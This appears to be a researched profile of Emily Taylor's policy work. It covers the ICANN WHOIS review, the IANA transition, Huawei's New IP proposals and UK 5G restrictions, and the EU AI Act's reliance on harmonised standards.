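# Emily Taylor on internet governance, cyber policy and the geopolitics of AI

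## Domain names, WHOIS and trust in ICANN, 2000–2016

Emily Taylor is a British lawyer who has worked on internet policy since about 2000. She is chief executive of Oxford Information Labs, a cybersecurity and internet policy company, and an associate fellow at Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute in London. Most of her work concerns who makes the rules for technology that crosses borders, and who can hold the rule-makers to account. She came to that question through domain names, which ICANN, a private corporation, has coordinated worldwide since 1998, so there is a long record of how such an arrangement performs. Her team has since advised the UK government on its strategy for AI and quantum standards, according to Chatham House's profile *Emily Taylor*, but she has published much more about the internet.

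Taylor trained as a solicitor at CMS Cameron McKenna and qualified into its intellectual property disputes department in 1998. She was director of legal and policy at Nominet, the registry for .uk names, from 2000 to 2009. From 2006 to 2012 she sat on the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which helps plan the UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that debates policy but cannot make binding rules. The Oxford Internet Institute lists her as a founding member of that group and as a co-founder of Netistrar, a company that sells domain names. She has edited the Journal of Cyber Policy since 2015, alongside her work at Oxford Information Labs, and later founded the Global Signal Exchange, which companies and public bodies use to share data on suspected scams.

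### Who runs the internet's names

A domain name is the readable address of a website or mail server, such as redcross.org. Computers find one another by number, and the Domain Name System translates the name into the number. The directory is divided among many name servers, which work together to supply the answer. A registry keeps the master list of names for one ending, such as .org or .uk, a registrar sells names under that ending to the public, and the buyer is called the registrant.

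ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates this system. The US government wanted a private body to do the job, and ICANN was founded in 1998 as a non-profit corporation under Californian law. It governs by contract rather than statute. A registrar that wants to sell .com names must accept ICANN's terms and can lose its accreditation if it breaks them. The contracts cover "generic" endings such as .com and .org, while national registries like Nominet largely write their own rules.

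ICANN is the usual example of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments take part in decisions. Registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users negotiate policy for generic domain names in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). Governments advise through a separate committee, and the board makes the final decision. Under multilateral governance, by contrast, governments decide among themselves, usually through a treaty body or a UN agency.

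The same divide separates the bodies that negotiate technical standards, the specifications that let products and networks from different makers work together. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, companies can join and contribute drafts, but only member states can vote, with one vote each. Most ITU standards pass by consensus without a vote. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the core internet protocols, has no formal members and takes no votes, and adopting its standards is voluntary. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue as an individual. The group's chair judges when it has reached "rough consensus", meaning that participants have addressed the serious objections even if some people still disagree.

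Open participation doesn't guarantee equal influence. In its introduction to *Human Rights Are Not a Bug*, the Ford Foundation warns that bodies like the IETF are dominated by the transnational corporations that own much of the infrastructure. The multistakeholder model is still popular. In a 2014 poll that the Council on Foreign Relations cites in *Web of Trust*, 57 percent of respondents chose it when asked who should run the internet. *The crucial and contested global public good*, an academic article on ICANN, also rates it above an intergovernmental model for transparency. But ICANN could be better than the UN alternative and still do its own job badly, and the question Taylor had to answer in 2010 was closer to whether it was doing that job well.

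### The WHOIS Review Team, 2010–12

WHOIS is a public service for looking up who registered a domain name. The protocol dates from 1982, when it was meant to help network operators contact one another. By 2012, .com and .net alone had more than 100 million registrations, and WHOIS still worked in much the same way. Anybody could type in a domain name and read the registrant's contact details.

In 2009 ICANN signed the Affirmation of Commitments with the US Department of Commerce. ICANN promised "timely, unrestricted and public access to accurate and complete WHOIS information", subject to applicable laws. It also promised that volunteers would review its WHOIS policy at least every three years to assess whether it was effective, met the legitimate needs of law enforcement and promoted consumer trust. Taylor chaired the first review team, which formed in October 2010. Its members came from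 registries, registrars, business and non-commercial users, governments and the police, and they worked for eighteen months, mostly in meetings and on mailing lists that outsiders could observe. The Affirmation called for privacy experts on the team but did not include privacy among the three tests.

Taylor described the conflict over WHOIS in an article that Oxford Information Labs republished as *ICANN WHOIS Review Deja Vu* (2013). Police, people with legal claims and anyone who wants to reach a site's owner have a legitimate need for reliable data. Individual registrants have an equally legitimate wish not to publish their home address, and for a political dissident or a member of a religious minority, publication can be dangerous. The conflict was harder to resolve because ICANN, which enforces the contracts that require accurate records, gets most of its funding from the registries and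 registrars who sign them. Those companies earn nothing from WHOIS. Registrars compete on price with thin margins, and most people who look up records are not their customers. Taylor added that the structure of the GNSO effectively gave the industry a veto over policy.

The main evidence on accuracy came from a study that ICANN commissioned in 2009–10 from the National Opinion Research Council (NORC) at the University of Chicago. According to ICANN's *WHOIS Policy Review Team Final Report* (2012), only 23 percent of WHOIS records met all of NORC's criteria, and over 20 percent fell into the two worst categories, "substantial failure" and "full failure". The 23 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a record passed only if it had a deliverable address and a name that NORC could link to it, and the registrant confirmed every detail in an interview. More than half the records fell in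 between. The 20 percent figure is more damaging, because in most of those cases the address was useless or the researchers could not link the name to it. Some of the apparent error arose because WHOIS could not handle Arabic, Cyrillic or other non-Latin scripts, so registrants had to transliterate their own names and addresses.

The team looked for ICANN's WHOIS policy but found only pieces of one, scattered across contracts, GNSO decisions and IETF documents. Consumer research it commissioned showed that the vast majority of people had never heard of WHOIS, and that many who tried it struggled to read the output. ICANN's compliance department, which was supposed to enforce the rules, gave the team conflicting information about its own staffing and budget. Taylor wrote in the Oxford Information Labs article that the department's head seemed unaware of the NORC study.

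All the members backed all sixteen recommendations. The team asked ICANN to make WHOIS a strategic priority, with progress counting towards the chief executive's incentives, and to set out its WHOIS policy in a single document. It wanted a senior executive to run compliance and report to a board committee that included nobody from the regulated industry. It also asked ICANN to halve the share of records in the two worst categories for accuracy within twelve months and halve it again in the next twelve, which would have cut it from just over 20 percent to just over 5. The team recommended that registrars and registrants who seriously or repeatedly broke the rules face penalties up to the loss of their accreditation or their domain names.

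To protect privacy, the team looked to services already on the market. A privacy service lists the registrant's name but withholds some or all of the other details. A proxy service registers the domain in its own name for the customer, who does not appear at all. ICANN had no rules for either. The team proposed that ICANN oversee these providers, perhaps through accreditation, with standard procedures for passing on messages and revealing a customer's identity.

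The Intellectual Property Constituency (2012), which represents trademark and copyright owners within ICANN, supported the 50 percent target and wanted to go further on proxies, since it considered names behind them "essentially unreachable". On an IETF mailing list, in a message quoted by a participant signing as sm (2012), Wendy Seltzer called the report "absurd" for stressing accuracy so heavily and neglecting privacy. Andrew Sullivan made what seems the better criticism on the same list, that different people want incompatible things from WHOIS and the report offered no framework for deciding between them. The team's unanimity partly depended on this gap, because everyone could agree that records should be accurate without agreeing on who should see them. Access matters because correcting a dissident's address in a public database makes the dissident easier to find. ICANN's Non-Commercial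 Users Constituency had suggested a possible solution during the consultation, which was that people might give registrars accurate data if they had some means of keeping it private.

### What ICANN did, and what replaced WHOIS

According to ICANN's 2012 call for comments on the report, the Affirmation gave the board six months to act. The call opened the third public consultation on the team's work in less than a year. In September ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee proposed rethinking WHOIS from first principles, and by Taylor's account the board then judged her team's report in light of that proposal. On 8 November, three days before the six months ended, the board told the chief executive to keep enforcing the existing rules and to increase outreach and compliance work. It also decided to form an expert group to start afresh.

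ICANN and Taylor differed on whether the board had accepted the report. ICANN's *WHOIS Review Implementation Home* dates the start of implementation to the board's acceptance of the report and refers to an action plan covering each recommendation. Taylor wrote that no casual reader of the board's response could think it meant to implement the recommendations. She was hardly a neutral judge of her own report's reception, but she made a telling comparison with the security and stability review team, which delivered its report a month after hers. By October the board had ordered staff to carry out all 28 of that team's recommendations. Taylor did welcome the appointment of a senior executive to work only on WHOIS.

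The EU's General Data Protection Regulation eventually forced ICANN to change its WHOIS rules. From May 2018 it exposed registrars to heavy fines for publishing personal data without a lawful basis. ICANN issued temporary rules that let registrars hide the data, and convened an Expedited Policy Development Process to write permanent ones. Taylor joined that process in 2018. ICANN's introduction to her lists her with the registrars, as co-founder of Netistrar, so she was now part of the industry whose veto she had criticised five years earlier.

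The public record for a generic name today usually omits an individual registrant's personal details. A police officer or trademark owner who wants them must request them and give reasons, and the registrar normally decides whether to release them. In January 2025 ICANN ended the general obligation to run WHOIS for generic names, in favour of the Registration Data Access Protocol, which handles non-Latin scripts and can show different amounts of data to different users. The protocol came out of the IETF group on whose mailing list Seltzer and Sullivan had complained. The outcome is close to what the non-commercial users had suggested. An outsider can no longer easily repeat NORC's study, because most of the data is no longer public.

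### "Bridging the Trust Gap"

The Affirmation was one of two ties between ICANN and the US government. The other was the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the authoritative database of domain names, IP addresses and protocol assignments. Historically, the US government approved every change to it. This approval was clerical, but other governments had long resented that one state held this role. In March 2014 the US Department of Commerce announced that it would hand the role to the "global multistakeholder community".

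Taylor (2015), in *ICANN: Bridging the Trust Gap*, examined what would constrain ICANN once US oversight ended. She wrote it for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which Chatham House ran with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. In a summary, Oxford Information Labs' *ICANN must bridge the trust gap in IANA transition*, she called that oversight a "symbolic umbilical cord". Without it, she argued, no outside body would constrain a private monopoly over resources on which the world's economies depend.

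Taylor based her case on how ICANN worked. It had no members, so nobody outside the board could remove a director. Directors owed their legal duties to the corporation, and its bylaws hardly mentioned the public interest. The board reviewed complaints against its own decisions, and an official review team confirmed a suspicion in the community that it rejected every one. ICANN held about $400 million in cash, and travel and related costs had reached 22 percent of turnover in 2014. Taylor alleged no financial wrongdoing, but she saw a risk in so much money being under so little scrutiny.

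ICANN was already very open, with public meetings, published documents and regular reviews, and Taylor thought this could be part of the problem. She argued that people who work under constant observation may become submissive or defensive, and that ICANN's staff felt besieged by volunteers who had come to feel entitled. More disclosure would not fix that. She took her remedy from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that democracies create trust through "the institutionalization of distrust", which means that people can safely trust an institution when they have the means to stop it. Domain Mondo's *ICANN, Dysfunction, the Public Interest, and the IANA Transition* (2015) reproduces this passage of the paper.

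Taylor proposed that ICANN acquire a membership drawn from the existing community groups, with one vote each. Members would approve bylaw changes, receive the accounts, appoint the auditors and, "as an ultimate sanction, recall directors", she said in PRWeb's *New report offers key ICANN accountability recommendations for successful IANA transition* (2015). She also wanted external financial checks like those in the public sector, and a single solution for all the IANA functions to avoid splitting them up.

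ICANN's community gained new powers without the legal status of membership. A working group produced twelve recommendations on accountability, which outside experts assessed for the US government in NTIA's *Attachment 6* (2016), and the handover followed that October. The new bylaws created an "Empowered Community" of ICANN's constituent groups that can remove directors and block some changes to the bylaws, but is expressly not a member of the corporation. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* explains that corporate membership can carry a defined set of voting, inspection and remedial rights, whereas the community has only the rights that ICANN's own rules assign to it. ICANN did keep the periodic reviews from the Affirmation, according to the Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022). Many people were pressing for similar reforms at the time,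 so crediting the result to Taylor's paper would overstate its influence.

The strongest published objection concerns governments. Taylor complained that the GNSO almost entirely excluded governments and ordinary users, so their views arrived late and decisions lost legitimacy. But Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that ICANN's governmental committee was already expanding its role and claiming special status over public policy, and that it was a mistake to treat a state as just another stakeholder. Unlike a registrar or a user group, a government that loses an argument at ICANN can still legislate at home.

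One weakness of Taylor's central proposal is that, if the members are the groups that already take part in ICANN, the companies that can afford to attend every meeting also get the votes. Taylor herself observed that the big players take part more because they can pay for it. Recall powers would make the board answer to these participants, but would do much less for the billions of people who use domain names and have never heard of ICANN.

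### "The Privatization of Human Rights"

Taylor's second paper for the Global Commission, *The privatization of human rights* (2016), extended the same concern to companies with far more users. Taylor argued that a handful of web platforms had come to manage people's privacy and free expression behind three illusions.

The first is the illusion of consent. Users of Google or Facebook must accept standard terms that give the company access to their private messages, location and much else, or not use the service. The law limits what companies can put in the small print of most consumer contracts. Taylor found little sign in the platforms' terms of the "reasonableness" that EU law on unfair contract terms requires, as The Register's *In this Facebook and Google-owned world, it's time to rethink privacy* (2016) reported. The terms also did not reflect necessity and proportionality, the tests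 that lawyers normally apply to an intrusion on privacy. Users who objected would often have to sue in California.

Platforms took on the work of finding and removing harmful content, partly to head off regulation and partly because states had failed to act. Despite the illusion of automation, the companies relied on large systems of human reviewers and were secretive about them. Taylor suggested a reason in Oxford Information Labs' *The Privatisation of Human Rights. New paper*: a company that polices speech on a state's behalf may have to answer for rights violations, without having a state's duties or procedures.

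Company algorithms choose what each person sees on a search page or news feed, though the results seem neutral. Facebook had demonstrated this when it altered the emotional content of users' feeds as an experiment without telling them beforehand.

Taylor's remedies were fairly modest. Platforms could offer paid versions that do not depend on personal data, and could treat public, private, ephemeral and lasting data differently. Governments, companies and civil society should develop content moderation procedures that comply with the rule of law. The paid option is the least convincing, since it makes privacy something richer users can buy.

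A later critique, *Neutral Governance*, raises a more fundamental objection, although its target is the wider project of governing platforms through international human rights law, not Taylor's paper. It warns that this project, which presents itself as neutral, may strengthen experts at the expense of ordinary politics. Two competent lawyers can apply the proportionality test to the same post and reach opposite answers, so somebody has to choose between them. For ICANN, Taylor had said who should decide, with members, votes and a power of recall. In her summary of the platform paper, she asks all stakeholders to cooperate but names nobody who could overrule Facebook.

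## Huawei, Chinese standards and a divided internet, from 2018

Taylor's criticisms of ICANN assumed a single internet. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, began telling members of the ITU that the internet had "fundamental problems" and needed a new infrastructure. By late 2019 Chinese delegations were also promoting New IP, a redesign of the internet's core protocols. In *Standardising the splinternet*, Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor (2020) argued that these proposals could break the global network into national or regional ones that no longer fully connect. The three also expected them to shift rule-making from multistakeholder bodies to governments. Stacie Hoffmann worked with Taylor at Oxford Information Labs, and Dominique Lazanski was an independent standards consultant.

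### What a state gains from standards

A technical standard can take years to negotiate, and most governments and companies see little benefit in sending people to the meetings. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a state that keeps attending gives its companies a head start in selling whatever becomes the standard, and lets its regulators cite an international agreement when they impose the same technology at home. A standard's design can also settle questions about rights that no legislature has debated, such as whether a person can go online without being identified.

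China had organised itself to gain these benefits. A 2018 law brought local, regional and national standards into one process and encouraged Chinese companies to take part in international work. The authors found no comparable strategy in Europe or North America, where governments preferred to leave standards to industry. But companies had been leaving the ITU, where private-sector membership in standards work fell from 650 to 188 over about twenty years.

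The authors also argued from trade law that countries cannot legally bar a technology that complies with standards from the ITU or its sister organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). This is too strong, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards but allow exceptions, including for national security. Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment even though it followed international standards.

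### What Huawei proposed

Huawei chaired Network 2030, a group that the ITU set up in July 2018 to explore future networks. In September 2019 Huawei presented New IP to the advisory group for ITU standards and asked for a long-term programme of work, with the ITU guiding the internet's development. Other Chinese proposals went to other ITU groups. Two contributions in March 2019 called for a new blockchain-based root for the Domain Name System. In September the technology company Alibaba and China's industry ministry proposed replacing the Domain Name System with another system of identifiers.

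Hoffmann and colleagues read all this as one programme, which they called "decentralised internet infrastructure" after Huawei's own term. That was a reasonable inference from the overlap in language and participants, but several organisations had filed the proposals with several groups, and nobody had published a complete design.

The most important technical change concerned the layers into which engineers divide the internet's work. The data link layer carries data over a single connection, such as the one between a phone and the nearest mast. The network layer above it gives the data a destination address and finds a route across many networks. Most of the complicated work happens in the devices at either end, while the networks between them act as "dumb pipes" that treat all data alike.

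According to the authors, the Chinese design would merge the two layers. Joining the network and sending data across it would become a single managed process, and the company running the connection could apply rules about who used which service. Control would move from users' devices to network operators, and in China the state owns the three largest operators.

Suppose a student sends a message to a friend abroad. Today her phone uses the Domain Name System to find the messaging service's numerical address. The app encrypts her text, and the phone splits it into packets labelled with that address. Her mobile operator and other networks pass the packets along without guaranteeing speed or delivery. The devices at each end check for missing packets and resend them. The operator can usually see which service she is using and can block it, but it cannot read the encrypted text. It may well know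 who she is, since many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, but the internet's protocols don't need that information.

Under the proposed design, her phone would first present an identifier, which the network would check against a shared ledger. The same layer would manage names and addresses, so she would also need it to find the messaging service. If her record carried a restriction, the operator could block the service or her whole connection before she sent anything. Otherwise the network would carry her message at a guaranteed speed and the ledger would log the activity, perhaps for the authorities to read. An order to cut her off could quickly reach every operator that shared the ledger. Huawei's proposals did not specify all these steps, and this half of the example follows the authors' reading of where the proposals led.

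### Why "decentralised" could mean centralised

A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a database that many parties hold in identical copies. Huawei's case for using one was that today's internet depends on a few central points of trust, such as the Domain Name System's root and the companies that certify websites. If any of them fails or misbehaves, everybody who relies on it is exposed. A shared ledger would supposedly remove that weakness.

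Hoffmann and colleagues replied that copying a database does not distribute power over it. Somebody still decides who may write to the ledger, who may read it and what happens to a person whose entry is irregular. If governments or state-owned companies make those decisions, thousands of copies only help them enforce the decisions everywhere at once. This is the best argument in the article. It doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it would apply equally to a ledger that a Western government controlled.

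They were less convincing when they denied that the Domain Name System was centralised. They cited research in which the eight largest providers handled 53.7 percent of lookups, and stressed that other providers handled the rest. But a share that large for eight companies supports Huawei's complaint. They accepted elsewhere that Western-led institutions had left concerns about concentration unresolved, and that this had given China an opening.

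Their worst case was a break into "two or 200 distinct intranets". An Eastern system would run on Chinese standards that the ITU had approved, and governments would control the standards and the identifiers. Countries that bought the equipment could be locked in for a technological generation, long enough for Western suppliers to disappear from some markets. A government could also isolate its own network but still connect to the outside when it wished. But the authors acknowledged that most experts did not think China wanted two incompatible internets. China's economy was too entangled with other countries' economies, and cutting people off might cause mass unrest.

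### How the predictions turned out

The article's strongest evidence concerns who took part in setting standards. China sent the largest delegations to the ITU and supplied about 10 percent of attendees at the IETF. In the ITU's security group, a China Telecom research centre provided editors, the people who maintain a draft standard, for five of twelve items on cloud computing and big data. Hikvision, a surveillance company under US sanctions, edited surveillance standards at the ITU and had marketed equipment that it claimed could recognise Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Sponsors could also take a rejected proposal to another body. After the ITU's security group rejected a proposal on surveillance cameras, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC accepted a similar one.

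Taylor gave MPs newer figures in January 2021, in evidence reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2021). Chinese nationals chaired or vice-chaired 10 of the 11 working groups in the ITU's standards arm and held 25 such posts in all. Some participants reported receiving more than 100 papers just before a meeting. She said that for Western countries it was "like waking up halfway through a chess game" and finding themselves three moves from checkmate.

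These numbers measure effort, not how many Chinese drafts became standards or whether anybody used those standards. The authors' own history of the Digital Object Architecture suggests that the gap between effort and adoption can be large. Bob Kahn, who co-invented the internet's core protocols, developed this alternative system of identifiers in the 1990s. The ITU's leadership later pushed it, with enthusiastic support from Russia and Saudi Arabia. Western governments and companies resisted, interest faded, and the system never spread far beyond archives and document management.

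Taylor told the MPs that New IP was at "quite an advanced state" in numerous ITU groups, but the ITU never adopted it. The IETF had already objected in March 2020 that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet the needs Huawei described, and that a separate system risked creating networks that could not work together. Huawei later promoted some of the same features as extensions to IPv6, the newer version of the existing Internet Protocol. Extensions are a much smaller threat to a single internet, although they can still give operators more control.

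Opposition stopped New IP, and Hoffmann and her co-authors were trying to provoke it, so the proposal's failure doesn't prove that their warning was foolish. But they gave readers no way to judge how likely their worst case was, and much of their argument is about what "could" happen.

Other research gives more reason to doubt that China wanted a split. Riccardo Nanni concluded in his doctoral thesis that Chinese actors had adapted to multistakeholder governance and gained from a connected internet. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center also cautioned against hype about digital standards. Huawei's commercial position fits Nanni's account better than the worst case, since a company that sells equipment around the world loses customers if its networks cannot connect to theirs. China could want both more government control over the internet and an internet that stays in one piece.

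The authors also feared that rival architectures would disrupt UN negotiations on how states should behave in cyberspace, which had collapsed in 2017. In March 2021 UN member states, including China, agreed a report on the subject by consensus. This is a weak test of the prediction because no rival architecture was in use.

A state can cut its people off from the internet without a new protocol, as Iran has done. In January 2026 Taylor's podcast discussed Iran's shutdown as a case of digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the networks, data and technology used on its territory. New IP might have made such control more precise, but the power to disconnect a country comes mainly from authority over the companies that run its networks, which standards bodies cannot remove.

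Mueller (2020), who had objected to treating governments as ordinary stakeholders at ICANN, went further and argued that there is no sovereignty in cyberspace. In his view, states that compete for it push the internet towards either national islands or a single global sovereign, and damage it in the process. He saw the pursuit of sovereignty as the problem, whichever government was doing it, while Taylor and her co-authors were more worried about which states would succeed. Chatham House's *Tackle the ‘Splinternet’* describes a contest that neither camp has clearly won, with both recruiting "swing states" that have yet to settle their own rules.

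The article's main recommendation was a Strategic Standards Group, through which like-minded countries would share information and analyse forthcoming standards with help from industry, academics and civil society. William Webb, an engineer who gave evidence alongside Taylor in 2021, said one government could do little alone because companies shape standards by writing the working papers, and a state would have to spend "inordinate amounts of money" hiring people to match them. Taylor agreed that Britain needed partners but pointed out that the D10, the alliance of ten democracies that MPs had in mind, did not exist.

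### The Journal of Cyber Policy

The article appeared in the Journal of Cyber Policy, a Chatham House journal that Routledge publishes and whose first volume dates from 2016. The journal covers technology policy broadly, and its early topics include surveillance and human rights and the social uses of blockchain. Taylor was its editor when it published her article, as the note on contributors discloses. Journals normally pass an editor's own submission to somebody else, but the formal statement reports no potential conflict of interest and does not explain who handled the review. The authors submitted the article on 11 May 2020 and revised it in June, and the journal accepted it on 13 July.

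By July 2024 the journal's page for the article by Hoffmann and colleagues showed 12,155 views and 22 citations. The Tony Blair Institute reused the article's comparison of internet layers in one of its own reports. Hoffmann and colleagues also presented their findings on the BBC and to the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to one another. Taylor still introduced herself to Parliament as the journal's editor in January 2021. A biography from July 2026 describes her as its former editor, although some other profiles list her as editor.

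### Huawei and Britain's 5G network

Britain meanwhile had to decide whether Huawei could help build its 5G mobile networks. The company had been in the country since 2003, and from 2010 a special centre overseen by the intelligence agency GCHQ examined its equipment. A 2019 report on the centre's work found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software and security practices, but no evidence of malicious behaviour, according to Verdict, a technology news site. That October, Taylor's company, Oxford Information Labs (Oxil, 2019), submitted written evidence on 5G to a parliamentary inquiry.

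On 28 January 2020 the UK government decided to restrict Huawei but not ban it. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) sets out the terms. Operators had to keep "high-risk vendors" out of the network's core, which processes and stores sensitive data, and away from sensitive locations. They could use such vendors for up to 35 percent of the access network, the masts and antennas that connect phones to the core. For 5G, the cap applied to both an operator's base stations and the traffic they carried. Taylor told the committee that 35 percent was close to Huawei's existing market share. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber security, called the figure a judgement rather than a scientific calculation.

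The policy made sense only if the core of the network could stay separate from the edge. Critics said that 5G would move processing towards the edge to reduce delays, so the edge would no longer be "dumb". US officials rejected the distinction. Verdict reported that Taylor, giving evidence in April 2020, accepted that the two parts could blend in theory but said that "in practice they are not going to". André Pienaar, a cybersecurity investor who appeared with her, expected them to blur, but only in five or six years. Even that was a problem for the policy, because operators keep network equipment for years.

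Taylor called the January decision the "least worst option". She said there was no concrete evidence of Huawei "overstepping the line", and that anyone choosing suppliers by nationality would have to trace Chinese parts through every other vendor's supply chain. Ericsson and Nokia, Huawei's main rivals, both had significant manufacturing operations in China. Telecoms Tech News (2020) quoted her warning that delaying 5G until all Chinese equipment had gone would "bring economic and social risks".

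The House of Commons Defence Committee put more weight on Huawei's ties to the Chinese state. It cited the company's ownership, its subsidies and a 2017 law that the UK government assumed let China compel any company based there to act on its behalf. Even a company that had done nothing wrong could be a risk, because China could give it a hostile order after its equipment was installed. The NCSC nonetheless advised that cybersecurity alone did not justify a complete ban.

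On 15 May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips, including the design software the industry relied on. Huawei would have to change its chips and suppliers, so British experts could no longer be confident of assessing the resulting equipment. On 14 July the British government therefore banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and told them to remove what they had by 2027. It estimated that its combined restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The ban also threatened to leave Britain with two main suppliers, so a fault at either could affect much of the country.

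### The Telecommunications (Security) Bill

The government then asked Parliament for legal powers to enforce the policy. In her evidence on the Telecommunications (Security) Bill on 19 January 2021, Taylor welcomed higher security standards, which the market had failed to reward. But she thought the Bill gave ministers very wide discretion with too few safeguards, exposed operators to almost unlimited liability in some cases, and made them pay for inspections by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom would therefore have little reason to consider whether an inspection was worth the money. It would also need skills it did not yet have.

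She also argued that Britain had been "fetishising 5G and a single company" for two years. Attackers had recently used software from SolarWinds, a trusted American supplier, to reach sensitive government departments in Britain and the United States. A policy based on a supplier's nationality would not have caught that attack. It also would not deal with the growing reliance on a few cloud companies, whose failures could stop many people from working.

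An MP asked both witnesses whether they agreed with removing high-risk vendors. Taylor said the decision had been "inevitable" after the sanctions, but she regretted it because it ended 17 years of treating every network as potentially vulnerable and judging equipment on evidence. She also expected the sanctions to strengthen China's determination to build its own supply chain, which would hasten the outcome they were meant to prevent. This is in some tension with *Standardising the splinternet*, which describes China as already pursuing technological independence as a long-term strategy. The sanctions may have sped up that existing strategy.

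The Act came into force in November 2021. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced binding directions to 35 operators in October. The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks remained the end of 2027. The deadline for removing it from network cores was extended by eleven months, to 31 December 2023, because the pandemic and supply problems had made the original date risky for a few operators.

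BT, which has used Huawei equipment heavily, missed even the later deadline for removing it from its core network. ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) reported that BT's mobile network, EE, did meet the 35 percent cap on Huawei 5G access equipment. BT said it was still on target to remove Huawei from the access parts of its mobile network by 2027, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*.

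The other operators' progress is harder to determine. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter of 28 April, answered a question about whether the four big mobile networks had complied at each stage. Ofcom said that it collects information on progress and reports it to ministers, but that the science and technology department would hold the record of any breaches. It added that national security exceptions might apply to future requests. The government is also revising the security code that accompanies the Act. It published its response to the consultation in June, as Jackson reported in *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code* (2026). Operators have until the end of 2027 to remove the last Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, and Ofcom's final scheduled progress report is due in 2028.

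## AI standards and US–China competition, from 2021

Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor had warned that technical standards can quietly settle questions about rights. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that would deliberately give such questions to standards bodies. In *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Mark McFadden, Kate Jones, Taylor and Georgia Osborn examined whether those bodies were capable of handling them. They wrote the study at Oxford Information Labs for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, using public documents such as the draft law and consultation responses.

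### How the draft law used standards

The draft law sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as "social scoring" by governments, and left most others almost unregulated. Nearly all its detailed rules applied to "high-risk" systems. Some of these were parts of products that already needed an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and machinery. Others were on a list of uses that could harm people's safety or rights, including policing, credit checks and recruitment. A company anywhere in the world that sold such a system in the EU would have to comply, and fines could reach €30 million or 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

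The requirements were broad, and the Commission planned to make them specific through harmonised standards, which the EU has used for ordinary products since 1985. Products built to a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. To get one written, the Commission consults interested groups and drafts a request, and a committee of member states votes on it. The request then goes to the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC (electrical technology) and ETSI (telecommunications), which write the standard. The presumption applies only once the Commission has checked the standard against the request and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies.

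The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Under the draft law, a company selling a program that ranks job applicants would have to assess and reduce risks throughout the program's life, train it on high-quality data, log what it did, document how it worked, let a human oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. The draft did not say how good the data or how accurate the program had to be. A harmonised standard would supply that detail. If the company followed the standard, regulators would presume that the program was lawful, and in some cases the company could do its own assessment instead of hiring an outside assessor.

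Suppose tests show the program shortlisting 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women with similar qualifications. A standard can specify how to measure that gap. In 2021 the international bodies ISO and IEC were already drafting a technical report on measuring bias in AI, which the authors thought could feed into a tool for checking compliance. But somebody has to decide whether a gap of ten is acceptable. If the standard sets a limit, a committee made up mostly of engineers has decided how much unequal treatment the law allows. Without a limit, the company can follow every step and still treat women unfairly.

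### Who writes the standards

McFadden and colleagues doubted that the standards bodies had the right people for such decisions. Most participants are engineers whose employers have a financial interest in the outcome. They are supposed to set those interests aside but tend to favour designs that suit their employers. In the ITU, governments similarly favour their national interests. McFadden and colleagues also found that experts on fundamental rights were largely absent from both kinds of body, and that those who did attend often felt unwelcome.

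EU law already required the European bodies to encourage small companies, consumer groups and social organisations to take part, but it gave only the small companies a right to free or cheap access. In 2021 the Commission consulted the public on its plans for European standards and received 138 responses. Few came from non-governmental organisations and none from a human rights group. The authors thought this absence was significant. It is striking, although a human rights group could easily miss a consultation on general standards policy.

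Rights are also harder to write into a standard than electrical safety. A manufacturer can predict most uses of a toy or a radio, but the maker of an AI program often cannot predict how it will be used, because customers build it into larger systems and use it for their own purposes. Others reached similar conclusions. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, pointed out that nobody had used harmonised standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, wrote that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

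Legitimacy matters more because the European Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials, that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though companies can choose whether to follow them. The Commission responded by checking draft standards more strictly, with help from outside consultants, and rejecting some. This reportedly caused long delays and damaged trust between the Commission, the standards bodies and industry.

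Under agreements with ISO and IEC, the European bodies usually let these international bodies take the lead, and 44 percent of the standards cited in the Official Journal derive from international ones. For AI, CENELEC planned to adopt the work of the joint ISO and IEC committee. European protection for job applicants could therefore depend on a text negotiated by countries with quite different laws. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, wanted standards that dealt specifically with European rights. But if Europe sets its own standards, companies have to build separate products for separate markets. The authors compared this with plug sockets, which differ between countries and would now be very expensive to unify.

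Their recommendations on this conflict are weak. They asked for a mechanism to balance European values against global compatibility but did not say who should strike the balance. They also suggested that the EU stop distinguishing between European and international standards bodies and judge each by how fairly it represents stakeholders and whether it respects human rights. The Commission seems very unlikely to give the same legal privilege to bodies it cannot instruct.

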